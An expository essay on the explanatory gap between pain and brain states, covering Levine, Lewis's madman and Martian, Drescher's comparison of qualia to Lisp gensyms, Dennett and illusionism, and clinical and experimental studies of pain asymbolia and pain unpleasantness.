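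The facts about nerves explain how pain makes us pull away from harm. A pin pierces the skin and excites nerve endings, these excite C-fibres, and the C-fibres set off movements that get the hand away from the pin. But our idea of pain also includes how it feels, and Levine finds nothing about C-fibre firing that makes it fit that feeling better than another. He says the same about the brain states that go with seeing red and green.

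Levine thinks the explanatory gap also explains why the link between pain and C-fibre firing seems contingent. As long as we can't see why two things go together, we can easily imagine one without the other. He credits Locke with the same idea about motions and sensations. So in his view the link is unexplained, at least for us, but that doesn't show it is contingent.

Some facts may have no explanation, though. Levine mentions the gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity. As far as he knew, physicists could not derive it from anything more basic, and he is content to accept it as a brute fact. He thinks the link between C-fibres and pain is different because consciousness occurs only in highly organised physical systems. A materialist expects brute facts in basic physics, and expects whatever happens in something as complicated as a brain to follow from them. This is a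 reasonable reply to a materialist, but a dualist such as David Chalmers can avoid the problem by adding basic laws that link brains with experiences.

The gap also limits what we could learn about pain in other creatures. Suppose we meet aliens who wince, complain and avoid injury as we do, but whose hydraulic nervous systems have "D-valves" that open where ours have C-fibres that fire. The aliens don't feel pain if pain is C-fibre firing, but they do if it is a broader state that includes both kinds of activity. The two hypotheses make the same predictions about humans. If we knew which feature of C-fibre firing made it hurt, we could look for that feature in the aliens. Without that knowledge, Levine argues, we could not discover which hypothesis is true, even if one of them is.

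### Is heat really so different?

The contrast between pain and heat depends on how completely science explains heat. In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, Chalmers and Jackson (2001) argue that to explain something in more basic terms, we must be able to derive it from them by reasoning alone. For example, someone who knew where every particle was, and who understood "water" to mean the clear, drinkable liquid in lakes and rivers, could in principle work out that water is H₂O. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker (1999) had already argued that good scientific explanations don't have to meet this standard. Polger's *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction* points out that the dispute matters because some arguments against physicalism rely on a contrast with cases such as water.

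If Block and Stalnaker are right, the lack of a derivation doesn't count against identifying pain with C-fibre firing, since nobody demands one for water. But Levine's contrast between pain and water doesn't depend on demanding a derivation. People who learn some chemistry are usually satisfied that water is H₂O, while people who learn a great deal about nerves may still wonder why a burn hurts. An identity theorist has to explain that difference, whether or not anyone can derive facts about water from facts about particles.

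### Asking why a thing is itself

One explanation is that people are asking a question that has no answer. Unwin gives the example of carbon, whose atoms have six protons. Someone who asks why they have six and not seven is asking why carbon is carbon and not nitrogen. Chemists had to discover the number, but nothing further explains why carbon has it. Similarly, if pain is C-fibre firing, there may be no further reason why the two go together, just as there is no further reason why Sting is always in the same room as Gordon Sumner, since they are the same person.

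In *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap*, Papineau thinks the impression of an explanatory gap comes entirely from an intuition that dualism is true, which stays with people even when they have evidence against it. On this account, people who keep asking why C-fibre firing hurts are still thinking of the firing and the pain as two things, whatever theory they officially hold.

Levine reverses this explanation. He thinks pain and C-fibre firing seem separable because we can't see why they go together. The alien case helps to decide between these views, since it would still puzzle someone who had no dualist intuitions. An identity theorist who was sure that pain was *some* physical state would still not know whether aliens could be in that state. So Papineau may be right about why people keep asking "why?", but that doesn't fully explain the gap.

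Polger and Sufka try to close the gap by showing how scientists could justify identifying pain with a state of the nervous system. Nobody who accepts atomic theory can sensibly wonder whether gold is made of atoms of some kind, and an equally good theory of the nervous system should rule out the same sort of doubt about pain. They point out that neuroscientists can already match several features of pain with features of the nervous system. Burning and crushing pains begin in different kinds of receptor, stronger pains go with more activity in the nerve fibres, and a pain's felt location corresponds to a place on the brain's map of the body.

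A stubbed toe often causes a sharp pain and then a dull one. At the speeds Bouchatta and colleagues measured in the arm, a signal would take about 0.02 seconds to travel a metre in the fastest pain fibres (48 m/s) and about 1.25 seconds in a C-fibre (0.8 m/s). Most accounts attribute the first pain to Aδ fibres, which are slower than the fastest fibres but still much quicker than C-fibres. The difference in speed explains why there are two pains and why one comes late, but not why the late one is dull or why either hurts.

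Polger and Sufka accept that neuroscience still lacks a general theory like the atomic theory, but they reply that chemists could know that uranium had an atomic number before they knew which one. Chemists, however, already had evidence that elements were kinds of atom, whereas the correlations between pain and activity in the nervous system also fit dualism. A dualist expects a law of nature to produce them. An identity theorist therefore has to argue on other grounds, for example that one state is simpler than two states connected by a law, or that identity makes it easy to see how pain can move a hand. These are serious reasons to accept the identity, and so to believe that C-fibre firing hurts in every possible world, but they don't help anyone understand why it does.

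### Two concepts of one state

Other physicalists say the gap lies between two ways of thinking about a single thing. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (Chalmers, 2006) examines this view, called the *phenomenal concept strategy*. We use a phenomenal concept to think of an experience by what it is like. Someone who has been burned before can think "that feeling again" without knowing anything about nerves. The concept of C-fibre firing comes from anatomy, and someone who had never felt pain could learn it. Since neither concept contains the other, a person can imagine C-fibre firing without pain even if the two concepts refer to one state.

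*Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (Lewis, 1983) describes an imaginary machine that helps to show how this could happen. One part stores information and reasons about it. The other makes a template of each pattern it is exposed to, and uses the template to recognise that pattern later. The machine can't make a template from a description, so it could hold a complete description of a pattern and still be unable to recognise it. Lewis used the machine to argue that someone who tastes Vegemite for the first time gains abilities to recognise and imagine the taste, but no new information. A defender of phenomenal concepts can instead use it to argue that if a template and a stored description happened to be of the same pattern, the machine could not work that out by reasoning, even though there would be only one pattern.

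The strategy provides the alternative explanation Kripke said was missing for why the link between pain and a brain state seems contingent. On this account, people have two unconnected concepts of the same thing when they think about pain, whereas they confuse heat with the sensation it causes. If that is right, we would expect people to feel a gap between pain and the brain state whether or not the identity theory is true, so the feeling is poor evidence against the theory.

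But unconnected concepts don't always leave people puzzled. A hiker with a perfect map can't tell from the map alone which point on it is "here", but once a passer-by points to the spot, the hiker doesn't go on to ask why *here* should be at that grid reference rather than another. After someone learns that pain is C-fibre firing, however, the question of why it hurts still seems to make sense. So defenders of the strategy have to say what is special about phenomenal concepts and, to remain physicalists, explain it in physical terms. They may be able to, but they would then have explained why people find the link puzzling without explaining why this particular brain state hurts while another tickles.

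### The madman and the Martian

Functionalists define pain by its typical causes and effects, so they can say that a science that explains those has explained pain. Levine replies that we can still ask why the state with that role feels as it does. He borrows an example from Ned Block, who imagined the population of China organised to carry out every function in a complete functional description of pain. It seems possible that the nation as a whole would not be in pain.

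Lewis showed how the feeling of pain can seem separable from its causal role in individuals too. In a 1980 essay, he described a madman whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach. It makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to stop it. Lewis also described a Martian whose pain has all the usual causes and effects but consists in the inflation of cavities in the feet (Alward, 2004, *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*).

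Lewis thought that both were possible, and that a good theory should say that both feel pain. The simplest forms of the identity theory and functionalism can each accommodate only one of them:

| | What is happening inside him | Does it play the role of pain in him? | Pain is C-fibre firing | Pain is whatever plays the role | Lewis's theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madman | C-fibre firing | No | In pain | Not in pain | In pain |
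| Martian | Inflated foot cavities | Yes | Not in pain | In pain | In pain |

Lewis's solution was to define pain separately for each population, such as humans or Martians. Pain in a population is the state that usually plays the role of pain in its members. The madman is human and his C-fibres are firing, so he is in pain even though the firing doesn't play its usual role in him.

Some readers complained that this said nothing about how pain feels. Lewis answered that "Pain is a feeling", so a theory of which states are pains is also a theory of which states feel painful. But then whether the madman hurts depends on how C-fibre firing works in other people, though most people would expect the way he feels to depend on him. If C-fibre firing had made most humans cross their legs and do mathematics, and some other state had made them nurse their burns, the madman would not have been in pain,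 even if everything in his body had been the same.

Lewis's theory also implies that the same brain state could have felt different. In 1972 Lewis had defined a mental state as the occupant of a causal role, and a brain state could have occupied a different role. If C-fibre firing had usually resulted from warm baths and led people to stay in them, it would have been a pleasure and would have felt like one. So on this theory the link between C-fibre firing and pain is contingent, but it is explained by what C-fibre firing usually does in humans.

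Kripke found this kind of view absurd because it implies that the very pain someone has now could have existed without being a pain. Lewis can consistently reply that the brain event would have existed but "pain" would not have been the right word for it. The difficulty remains, because if hurting is what makes a particular pain the event it is, an event that didn't hurt would have been a different event. The choice between Kripke's and Lewis's positions depends on whether a feeling could have existed without its felt quality, and the examples of the madman and the Martian can't settle that.

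### Reducing and connecting

Unwin thinks philosophers have asked for the wrong kind of explanation. To *reduce* one subject to another, we derive the first subject's laws from the second's, using statements that connect their vocabularies. Chemistry needs statements such as "a carbon atom has six protons", and nobody asks for an explanation of those. To reduce colour experience to neuroscience, we would need a statement such as "a person sees red if and only if their brain is in state X", but that is the statement we wanted to explain.

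Unwin proposes looking for connections instead, both among felt qualities and between felt qualities and the brain. His model is a music synthesiser, which builds sounds from settings for pitch, loudness, how quickly a note begins and so on. Musicians can often predict how a new combination of settings will sound. Unwin suggests three settings for hues: unmixed or mixed; warm, neutral or cool; and sharp, neutral or not sharp. Red is unmixed, warm and not sharp, while purple is mixed, neutral and not sharp. These settings give 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations, eight of which correspond to familiar hues. Some of the other ten may be impossible, and some may describe hues that nobody has seen. Unwin admits that the scheme is crude. The doubts about whether warmth and sharpness really belong to colours also apply to it.

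Hardly anyone worries that a light might seem to grow dimmer to one person while it seems to grow brighter to another, or that someone might secretly feel great pleasure where others feel severe pain. Unwin doesn't rule out such cases, but he thinks they seem contrived because brightness and pain, unlike hue, have an obvious structure that fits their causes. Bouchatta and colleagues found a fit of this kind when they pressed on people's skin with a small probe. The harder it pressed, the more the pain fibres fired, and the more often a group of 21 volunteers found the sensation unpleasant.

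This would be a partial explanation. If we accept that activity in these fibres hurts, we can explain why a harder press hurts more, and where and when it hurts. We would have fewer facts to accept without explanation, but we would not have explained why the activity hurts at all. Unwin thinks this is not a failure, because good explanations are always partial.

However, a sense of naturalness is not a reliable guide. More pressure may seem to suit more pain only because we have always felt them together, and Unwin concedes that the easiest way to stop being puzzled is to lose interest. A better test is whether we can use the settings for known hues to predict how an unfamiliar hue would look. If people who then saw it confirmed the prediction, the connections would have explained something.

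Unwin also denies that a contingent link must be arbitrary in every sense. The law of gravity may be contingent, but it explains the orbits of the planets, and nobody says that the planets could just as easily have moved differently. Similarly, if a law of nature links C-fibre firing with pain, the firing could have felt different only if that law had been different, so it would be wrong to say that, as things are, it could just as easily have felt like a tickle.

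If pain simply is a kind of brain state, as the identity theorists whom Kripke criticised believe, then the state that a burn causes could not have felt like a warm bath, even if the laws of nature were different. But people who knew everything about that state might still imagine that it felt pleasant, and find nothing in the nerves to explain why it hurts. The link between the state and the pain would then seem as arbitrary as if God or a law of nature had joined two separate things.

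## A computer program that makes up its own symbols

The link between a brain state and a pain may seem arbitrary partly because the brain has little access to how its own sensations work. Gary Drescher, an artificial intelligence researcher, developed this idea in his book *Good and Real* by comparing a quale to a *gensym*, short for "generated symbol", in the programming language Lisp.

Lisp programmers choose most of the symbols in their programs, such as "price" or "total". The gensym function instead creates a new symbol every time it runs. According to LispWorks' *Function GENSYM*, the function names the symbol with the letter G and a number from a counter, unless the programmer chooses another prefix. Programmers use these symbols for temporary variables to avoid clashes with other variables in the code. GNU's *Creating Symbols* notes that the name matters only if the program prints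 it. Two gensyms can share the printed name G100 and still be different symbols to the program.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Gary Drescher, July 18, 2016* (2016) quotes the book's description of a gensym, which has "no parts or properties" that the program can discern except its unique identity. The program can check whether two variables hold the same gensym, but it can't examine a gensym to find out what it stands for.

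Drescher thinks the brain may label sensations in much the same way. In his model, a memory system he calls the Cartesian Camcorder records some mental events, and a person becomes conscious of an event when other parts of the brain replay the recording. The recording is only a summary. It might include the fact that light and darkness differ, but not how the brain registers either one.

### Two programs that sort fruit

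Suppose two copies of a program sort fruit by the light it reflects. When a copy receives a new kind of light, it generates a symbol and uses it for that kind of light from then on. An operator shows the copy which bin the fruit belongs in, and the copy stores the answer with the symbol. The first copy starts with a tomato, then a lime, then a blueberry, and the second starts with a lime, then a blueberry, then a tomato.

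| Fruit | First copy's symbol | Second copy's symbol | Bin that both copies use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | G1 | G3 | Left |
| Lime | G2 | G1 | Middle |
| Blueberry | G3 | G2 | Right |

Both copies will put a second tomato in the left bin, and both will report that a tomato differs from a lime. Nobody could tell from the sorting which symbols each copy uses.

The two copies spell their symbols for tomatoes differently, but the spelling doesn't affect the sorting. We can't use Lisp's test for sameness to decide whether they are the same symbol, because it only compares symbols inside one running program. We can say that the first copy's G1 does the same job as the second copy's G3. Once we have paired every symbol by the job it does, there is nothing more to discover about whether the symbols match.

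Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, makes a similar comparison with numbers. Mathematicians can build the whole numbers out of sets in more than one way. In one version, 3 is the set containing 0, 1 and 2, and in another it is the set containing only 2. Since 2 + 1 = 3 in both, nobody doing arithmetic needs to ask which set is really 3. Rapaport suggests that a physical state plays the role of red in a mind the way one of these sets plays the role of 3.

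If someone swapped G1 and G2 everywhere in the first copy, including in its stored instructions, it would sort fruit as before. If they swapped the symbols only for newly arriving light, it would put tomatoes in the bin for limes. The hue-rotating goggles made the second kind of change, because they didn't alter the wearers' memories.

The symbols are arbitrary in that they don't resemble fruit, they could have been different, and exchanging them everywhere would have no practical effect. But their assignment can be explained. The first copy uses G1 for tomatoes because a tomato came first. If qualia are like gensyms, a similar accident of development might explain why a particular label goes with red light, even if that label has no advantage over any other.

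An engineer could still compare the electrical patterns that store the symbols in two computers, and an identity theorist could say that two people's qualia match when their brain states do. So the comparison with computers makes questions about matching qualia meaningless only if a quale is what the rest of the brain can learn from a label, rather than the physical state that serves as the label.

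McDermott (2014), in *The Logic of Qualia*, offers a way to resist the identity theorist. A physical state represents something only when read in a particular way, and more than one reading may work. Some viruses, for example, have overlapping genes, so the same stretch of genetic code gives different instructions depending on where the reading starts. McDermott argues that apparent cases of swapped colours are just different but equivalent ways of reading brain states as representations.

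### Simple, private and indescribable

Gensyms would explain why red seems to have no parts. The part of the brain that thinks about red would receive only the finished label, however much processing went into it. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, made a similar point in *The fuzziness of qualia*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2011. He guessed that 15 or 20 layers of processing come between the eye and the word "orange", even though saying that something is orange feels immediate.

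Such symbols would also explain why nobody can describe red to a person who has never seen it. If the first copy of the sorting program printed "G1" for tomatoes, the output would be no use to the second copy, which uses G1 for limes. The copies could communicate if each learned to print "red" for whatever symbol tomatoes produced. People learn colour words in this way, but the symbol is not a word. Defenders of the comparison have stressed in online discussions that people see blue whether they call it "blue" or "azul" or have no name for it.

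Drescher thinks that people can't describe red because they lack access to how their brains compute it, and that an outside scientist could in principle find those details. Philosophers often take the opposite view, connecting the difficulty of describing qualia with the special access that people have to their own minds.

McDermott gives a similar account and adds a reason why people believe in qualia. He thinks the brain compares colours using numbers, or levels of nerve activity, that people can't inspect. They notice that red differs from green but don't know how they can tell, so they suppose each colour has an inner quality that makes the difference.

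### Dennett's coffee tasters

Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, had already argued that there are no qualia as philosophers usually describe them. He accepts that experiences have properties, but denies that any of these are impossible to put into words, independent of a person's reactions, private, or directly known, as qualia are supposed to be.

One of his examples concerns two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who used to love the coffee their company makes and now dislike it. Chase says that it tastes the same as ever but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker. Sanborn says that his standards haven't changed but that the coffee no longer tastes the way it did. Each relies on his memory of a taste from years ago, so either could be wrong.

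Tests could settle an extreme case. If Chase couldn't recognise a coffee he had sipped minutes earlier, we would have little reason to trust his memory of one from six years ago. But when the change in taste and the change in standards are both small, Dennett thinks that neither the tasters nor brain scientists could tell them apart. He concludes that people don't know directly whether their qualia have stayed the same. And if disliking the coffee changes how it tastes, the taste isn't independent of the drinker's reactions.

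The example shows that people can be wrong about how a taste compares with one they remember. It is less clear that Chase could be wrong about how the coffee tastes to him now. Dennett replies that knowing "how it is with me right now" is worthless if it doesn't help settle which taster is right. But it may be useful in other ways, since a person who knows that their hand hurts has a reason to want the feeling to stop, even if they don't compare it with an earlier one.

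Dennett's own account is close to Drescher's. He writes that the difference between imagining a purple cow and a green one might be a single zero or one in one of the brain's "registers". He also gives another explanation of why felt qualities can't be described, based on the case of the spies Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Two people who had to recognise each other each carried half of a torn Jell-O box. The torn edge was so irregular that the only practical way to specify the matching shape was to hold up the other half. Dennett thinks that someone who points inwardly to "this red" is likewise holding up a detector of a complicated property of things in the world.

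A gensym and a torn edge are both hard to describe, the gensym because it has no parts the program can examine and the edge because it has too much detail. Dennett's comparison of sensations to a torn edge fits better with what happens when people train their senses. The low E string of a guitar may sound like one simple note, but a listener who then hears one of its overtones alone can often pick it out when the whole string sounds again. So a sensation can turn out to have parts, which a Lisp program could never find in a gensym.

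### Orange is more like red than blue

Bare gensyms are either the same or different, but colours can be more or less alike. In reply, Open Philanthropy suggests that the brain might pass on some information about distances along with each label. Suppose it codes colours by their amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 1, so that red is (1, 0, 0), orange is (1, 0.5, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 1). The distance between two colours is

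d = √((R₁ − R₂)² + (G₁ − G₂)² + (B₁ − B₂)²)

This gives distances of 0.5 between red and orange, 1.41 between red and blue, and 1.5 between orange and blue. If the rest of the brain received these distances but not the codes, a person could tell that orange is closer to red than to blue without being able to say what red is like. This describes people better than the original comparison, because people can say a good deal about how colours compare.

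In *Qualia Disqualified*, a chapter of *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett imagines a robot that works in a similar way. It stores the red of the American flag as number 163 and registers the red of Santa Claus's suit as 172. It subtracts the first number from the second and judges the suit to be a somewhat deeper red. Dennett says that people compare remembered colours in essentially the same way, though their colour spaces are much richer.

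Adding distances between the labels makes it harder to swap them without the change being noticed. In the simple code above, rearranging the three amounts leaves every distance the same, but the human quality space seems more irregular and might not allow any such swap. The labels would then not be arbitrary in the sense of being interchangeable, although the code behind them could still have been different.

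Defenders of the comparison admit that it is incomplete, since it leaves open what kind of code the brain uses and why colours vary in shade independently of sounds. Neuroscientists can investigate both questions, so graded similarity seems to be a reason to improve the proposal rather than abandon it.

### Why avoid one label and not another?

Pain is more difficult because the feeling itself seems to be a reason to avoid it. Suppose a program uses G7 for burns and G8 for warm baths, and has an instruction to escape from whatever produces G7. If someone exchanged the two symbols throughout the program, it would still escape from burns. It escapes only because of the instruction, since G7 is no more unpleasant than G8. But a person with a burn seems to want the pain to stop because of how it feels.

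Drescher replies that humans have a built-in tendency to avoid certain sensations, and that they notice this aversion and mistake it for a badness in the sensation itself. He cites patients who feel pain but are not driven to avoid it as evidence that the sensation can occur without the aversion.

Dennett makes a similar argument about the unease most people feel at the sight of a snake. One explanation is that snakes produce an unpleasant quale, and people react to that. Another is that seeing a snake releases adrenaline, prepares the body to fight or flee, and brings thoughts of danger to mind. Dennett thinks the first only appears to explain the reaction, like the claim that a pill causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

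Drescher and Dennett disagree about what would happen if a burn stopped bothering someone. On Drescher's account, the sensation could stay the same without the aversion. Dennett identifies the quale with the whole set of reactions, so for him the quale would have changed. On both accounts, though, a burn could not feel pleasant while the person's reactions to it, including their thoughts and emotions, stayed exactly the same.

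The spinal reflex that pulls a hand from a flame shows that avoidance alone isn't enough for pain. A defender therefore has to say which kinds of avoidance matter. Drescher distinguishes fixed responses from systems that predict what different actions would lead to and choose the one they value most. Perhaps pain gives a low value to any plan that would bring more of it. That would explain why a burn affects what a person does a week later, but someone could still ask why a low value should hurt.

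People may also be wrong about why pain matters. Kammerer argued in 2022 that conscious experience doesn't have the special moral importance most people give it. His argument depends on the assumptions that minds are physical and that introspection gives a false picture of experience, for example by making it seem non-physical. Someone who thinks a burn is obviously bad because of how it feels has reason to doubt the second assumption.

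### The quality itself

A theory can explain why people can't describe red and still not explain why red looks the way it does. Critics in online discussions complain that the gensym account gives people a colourless state with a colour label attached. Defenders answer that *having* the label is what seeing the colour is like, but the critics are asking why that should be so.

*Functionalism, Revisionism, and Qualia* (Chrisley and Sloman, 2016) quotes the philosopher Peter Carruthers on what a theory of conscious experience should explain. He says it should explain why the properties of experience seem intrinsic, indescribable, private and infallibly known, and gensyms help with much of this. But he also says, without using the word "seem", that the theory should explain how experiences have a feel at all. A program's inability to inspect its own symbols doesn't explain that.

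In Frank Jackson's 1982 story, Mary is a scientist who learns every physical fact about colour vision while living in a black-and-white room. When she comes out and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. On the gensym account, she knew all about the label, but her brain had never produced it. McDermott says she acquires beliefs about an inner quality, and that these beliefs are false even though she can't doubt them.

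Dennett doubts that she would learn anything. He says that if her captors tried to trick her with a blue banana, she would recognise the colour from her reactions, because she would already know exactly how blue affects her nervous system. This may show that she could name the colour, but not that she already knew how it would look.

Chrisley and Sloman accept that qualia exist but would revise what people believe about them. They suggest that "qualia" refers to whatever states of the brain's information processing cause people to talk about qualia. People with mistaken theories of gold were still talking about gold, and people who think qualia are indescribable may likewise be wrong about something real. So gensyms could explain what qualia are without implying that they don't exist.

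*Illusionism* goes further and holds that felt qualities only seem to exist. Dennett says he agrees "wholeheartedly that there seem to be qualia". *Why Qualia Aren't Like Unicorns*, which defends qualia, illustrates the illusionist view by noting that a thought about a unicorn is a real event even though there are no unicorns. Chrisley and Sloman point out that an illusion usually involves a real thing that looks different from how it is, so illusionists are describing a hallucination. They add that this makes illusionism harder to defend, since it seems only someone who has experiences can hallucinate.

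Frankish (2016) replies in *Not Disillusioned* that insisting felt qualities are real begs the question. Illusionists accept that people have a powerful intuition that these qualities are real. But they think that, while neuroscience is at such an early stage, it is more reasonable to look for an explanation of the intuition than to trust it.

Some critics outside academic philosophy reject the intuition entirely. They start from the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Anyone can correct that mistake by measuring the lines, but nobody can check the belief in raw experience by measurement, so these critics give it no weight. They also note that people describe qualia only by their usual causes, such as the smell of coffee, and conclude that there are no inner qualities to describe. Gensyms show that this conclusion doesn't follow, because a program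 can describe G1 only by what produces it, yet G1 exists in its memory.

Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees with Frankish that if everything is physical, felt qualities must be an illusion. But he rejects physicalism, partly because he thinks physicalist illusionism undermines the evidence for physicalism, since people formed their picture of the physical world from experience. An illusionist can reply that observations must carry reliable information, as a thermometer reading does, but don't need felt qualities.

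*P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* summarises Chalmers's view that qualia are a further fact that nobody could deduce from the positions of all the particles. But a zombie would talk about the indescribable look of red just as people do. Dennett compares qualia with no physical effects to fourteen undetectable gremlins in each cylinder of a car engine, which nobody could have evidence for. This is a strong objection to epiphenomenalism, but not to the identity theory, on which qualia do have physical effects.

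Identity theorists can therefore accept everything Drescher says about labels and still believe in felt qualities. If a person's brain used labels it couldn't inspect, that person would struggle to describe red whether or not red had a felt quality beyond its label, so the difficulty of describing red doesn't support either view.

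## Patients who feel pain and do not mind it

Drescher argued that the sensation of pain is separate from the aversion to it, citing patients who say something hurts but do nothing to stop it. Many pain researchers also divide pain into two parts. The *sensory* part includes where the pain is, how strong it is and whether it burns or stabs. The *affective* part is how unpleasant it is. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (2015), Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues explained the difference to a patient by comparing pain to a radio. A listener can say how loud the radio is separately from how much the sound bothers them.

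If the unpleasantness of pain is separate from the sensation, the sensation that a burn causes might have been pleasant. But nobody could remove the unpleasantness without changing the sensation if the two are the same thing.

### Anna H.

In August 1927, a 73-year-old saleswoman known in the medical literature as Anna H. entered the psychiatric and neurological clinic of the University of Vienna after a stroke. She had trouble speaking and carrying out deliberate movements. According to Jahn and Steinberg's *Die Schmerzasymbolie* (2020), her doctors tested her response to pain by pricking, striking and pinching her all over her body and holding a flame to her finger. They also whistled shrilly beside her ear and burned magnesium wire in front of her eyes.

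She noticed all of it and sometimes twitched or rubbed the spot as if it itched, but she never tried to get away. She agreed that the pricks hurt, yet she said things like "Ow, that did me good!" and offered the doctors more of her body to prick. She stayed friendly when they threatened her with a knife and a hammer, and she injured herself with a needle and tweezers, apparently out of curiosity.

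Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel published Anna H.'s case in 1928 and named the condition *pain asymbolia*. *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* (Klein and Duval, 2023) reports that neurologists already used "asymbolia" for a failure to connect words and other signs with their meanings. The name therefore suggests that she felt the pinprick but didn't grasp its significance. She died three months after her stroke, and an autopsy found damage in the left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. By 1930 Schilder had described eleven such patients.

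Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, studied six more patients, five with strokes and one with a head injury. None pulled away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body, and five ignored spoken threats. The brain damage was on the left side in four patients and on the right in two, but it always included the insula, the region of cortex that also receives taste signals. They suggested that the damage had cut connections between sensory areas and the *limbic system*, a group of brain structures involved in emotion.

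These patients could still tell when a stimulus became painful. In *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*, Griffith and Kind (2023) report a test in which three of the six patients received an electric current of increasing strength. On average, they first called it painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people, a difference of about 31%. The gap between that current and the one they could no longer tolerate was more than 600% greater than in the healthy group.

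Their indifference went beyond pain. Bain (2014), in *Pains that Don't Hurt*, describes an earlier patient who recognised the horn of an approaching lorry but did nothing, and the lorry almost ran him over.

### About thirty patients

Pain asymbolia is very rare. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30. Griffith and Kind think the reports are too inconsistent to show that these patients feel pain at all. When the Vienna doctors pricked Anna H.'s hand and asked whether it had hurt, she said it had, but that she didn't know what it was and that perhaps her heart hurt. Two patients in a 1948 report insisted that a pin did not hurt even when it drew blood. Most of the patients had *aphasia*, difficulty using or understanding language, so they may not have understood the questions.

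Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that the insula lies close to the brain's language areas, so a stroke can easily damage both. A few patients had asymbolia with little or no aphasia. Patients who never reported pain may have had a different condition, in which people don't feel it. Excluding them is a fair way to define asymbolia, but then the evidence for it comes from fewer than 30 people. Even the reports of automatic responses conflict. Anna H.'s heart rate and pupils did not react normally to pain, but Berthier's patients had normal heart rate and sweating responses.

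Other examples of people who feel pain without minding it are more common, but none is clear-cut. Some patients who take morphine say that the pain is still there but no longer troubles them. Duval and Klein concede that people on large doses of morphine are not ideal witnesses. People with *depersonalisation*, a feeling of detachment from oneself, may describe something similar. Gerrans (2024), in *Pain suffering and the self*, quotes one who felt so detached from a pain that it seemed like "somebody else's pain".

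The evidence on which parts of the brain make pain unpleasant is also mixed. A virus had destroyed 90% of the insula, 99% of the anterior cingulate cortex and all of the amygdala in a man known as Roger. Researchers associate all three areas with the unpleasantness of pain. Feinstein and colleagues asked him to keep a hand in water at 0 °C for as long as he could. He lasted 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 for 29 healthy men. He rated the pain's intensity on two trials and its unpleasantness on two others. Three of the four ratings were 10 out of 10, and the fourth was 8.7.

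So people can find pain extremely unpleasant with almost none of these areas left, which counts against the idea that the insula is where pain becomes unpleasant. But Roger's case doesn't show that Berthier's patients were wrong about what they felt. They had only recently had their strokes, whereas Roger fell ill at 28 and was studied at 55, so his brain had had years to adjust. Feinstein and colleagues add that no later study had reproduced the 1988 finding.

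### Changing the unpleasantness

Experiments on healthy people avoid the problems of brain damage and aphasia. In *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997), Pierre Rainville and colleagues used hypnosis to change how unpleasant a pain felt without changing how strong it felt. According to Hypnosis and Suggestion's *Hypnosis and pain research (hypnotic analgesia research)*, highly hypnotisable people put a hand in water at a neutral 35 °C or a painful 47 °C while a scanner measured their brain activity. The hypnotist suggested that the pain would feel either more or less unpleasant.

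The suggestions altered activity in the anterior cingulate cortex but not in the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives signals about touch and pain from the body. In a companion experiment, reported in *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain*, the suggestions concerned the strength of the pain instead, and activity in the primary somatosensory cortex changed. In *Pain Intensities*, Soland cites a 2013 experiment by Valentini and colleagues in which hypnosis also changed a pain's unpleasantness independently of its strength.

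People chosen because they respond well to suggestion might report what the hypnotist told them to feel, though the brain scans make this less likely. The suggestions were meant to change how unpleasant the pain was, not to make it pleasant. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex changes with unpleasantness but may not produce it. Surgeons have cut part of this area to relieve chronic pain, but Feinstein and colleagues report that in the only two studies that then measured patients' responses to painful heat or cold, the pain had become more intense and more unpleasant.

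Experiments on mice can be more precise. *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain* (Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues, 2019) describes a group of nerve cells in the amygdala that became active when something hurt the animals. When the researchers silenced these cells, the mice still pulled away from a painful stimulus. Mice usually avoid a place where they have been hurt, but Scientific American reports that these mice did not. They were no less anxious than before and responded normally to rewards, so the silencing had not just made them calmer or duller.

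The researchers conclude that the cells encode the unpleasantness of pain. The behaviour fits that conclusion, but the mice may not have felt the sensory part of pain either. Pulling away can be a spinal reflex, so it doesn't show that the mice felt anything. The result also may not apply to people, since Roger had no amygdala and still found pain extremely unpleasant.

### Chilli peppers and a bitten cheek

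Many people enjoy chilli peppers even though, or because, they burn the mouth. Paul Rozin and colleagues called this kind of enjoyment *benign masochism* in 2013. On their account, the body reacts as if it were in danger, and people take pleasure in knowing that it isn't. If so, the burning could be as unpleasant as ever but outweighed by a separate pleasure.

The psychologist Brendan Zietsch thinks people can also like the pain itself. In *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness* (2024), he writes that he often bites the inside of his cheek because he likes the sensation. The pain grows as he bites harder, and he stops liking it just before he would probably injure himself. He says he notices no other pleasure that would make the pain worth putting up with, and that other people have told him they experience the same thing.

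Someone could object that a sensation Zietsch likes isn't pain. He answers that if "pain" means something people dislike, then pain repels them by definition, and we learn nothing about the sensation from that. Someone could also object that the gentle bite and the hard one produce different kinds of sensation. He replies that he tried it again as he wrote, and only the strength of the sensation changed. But the bite he likes is always weaker than the bite he dislikes, so he has not found one sensation that is pleasant at one time and unpleasant at another.

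Zietsch also asks readers to press a fingernail into their palm until it hurts slightly, then imagine exactly the same feeling in an eyeball. The feeling is hardly unpleasant in the palm but would be alarming in the eye. Here too, part of the sensation has changed, because a pain's location belongs to its sensory component.

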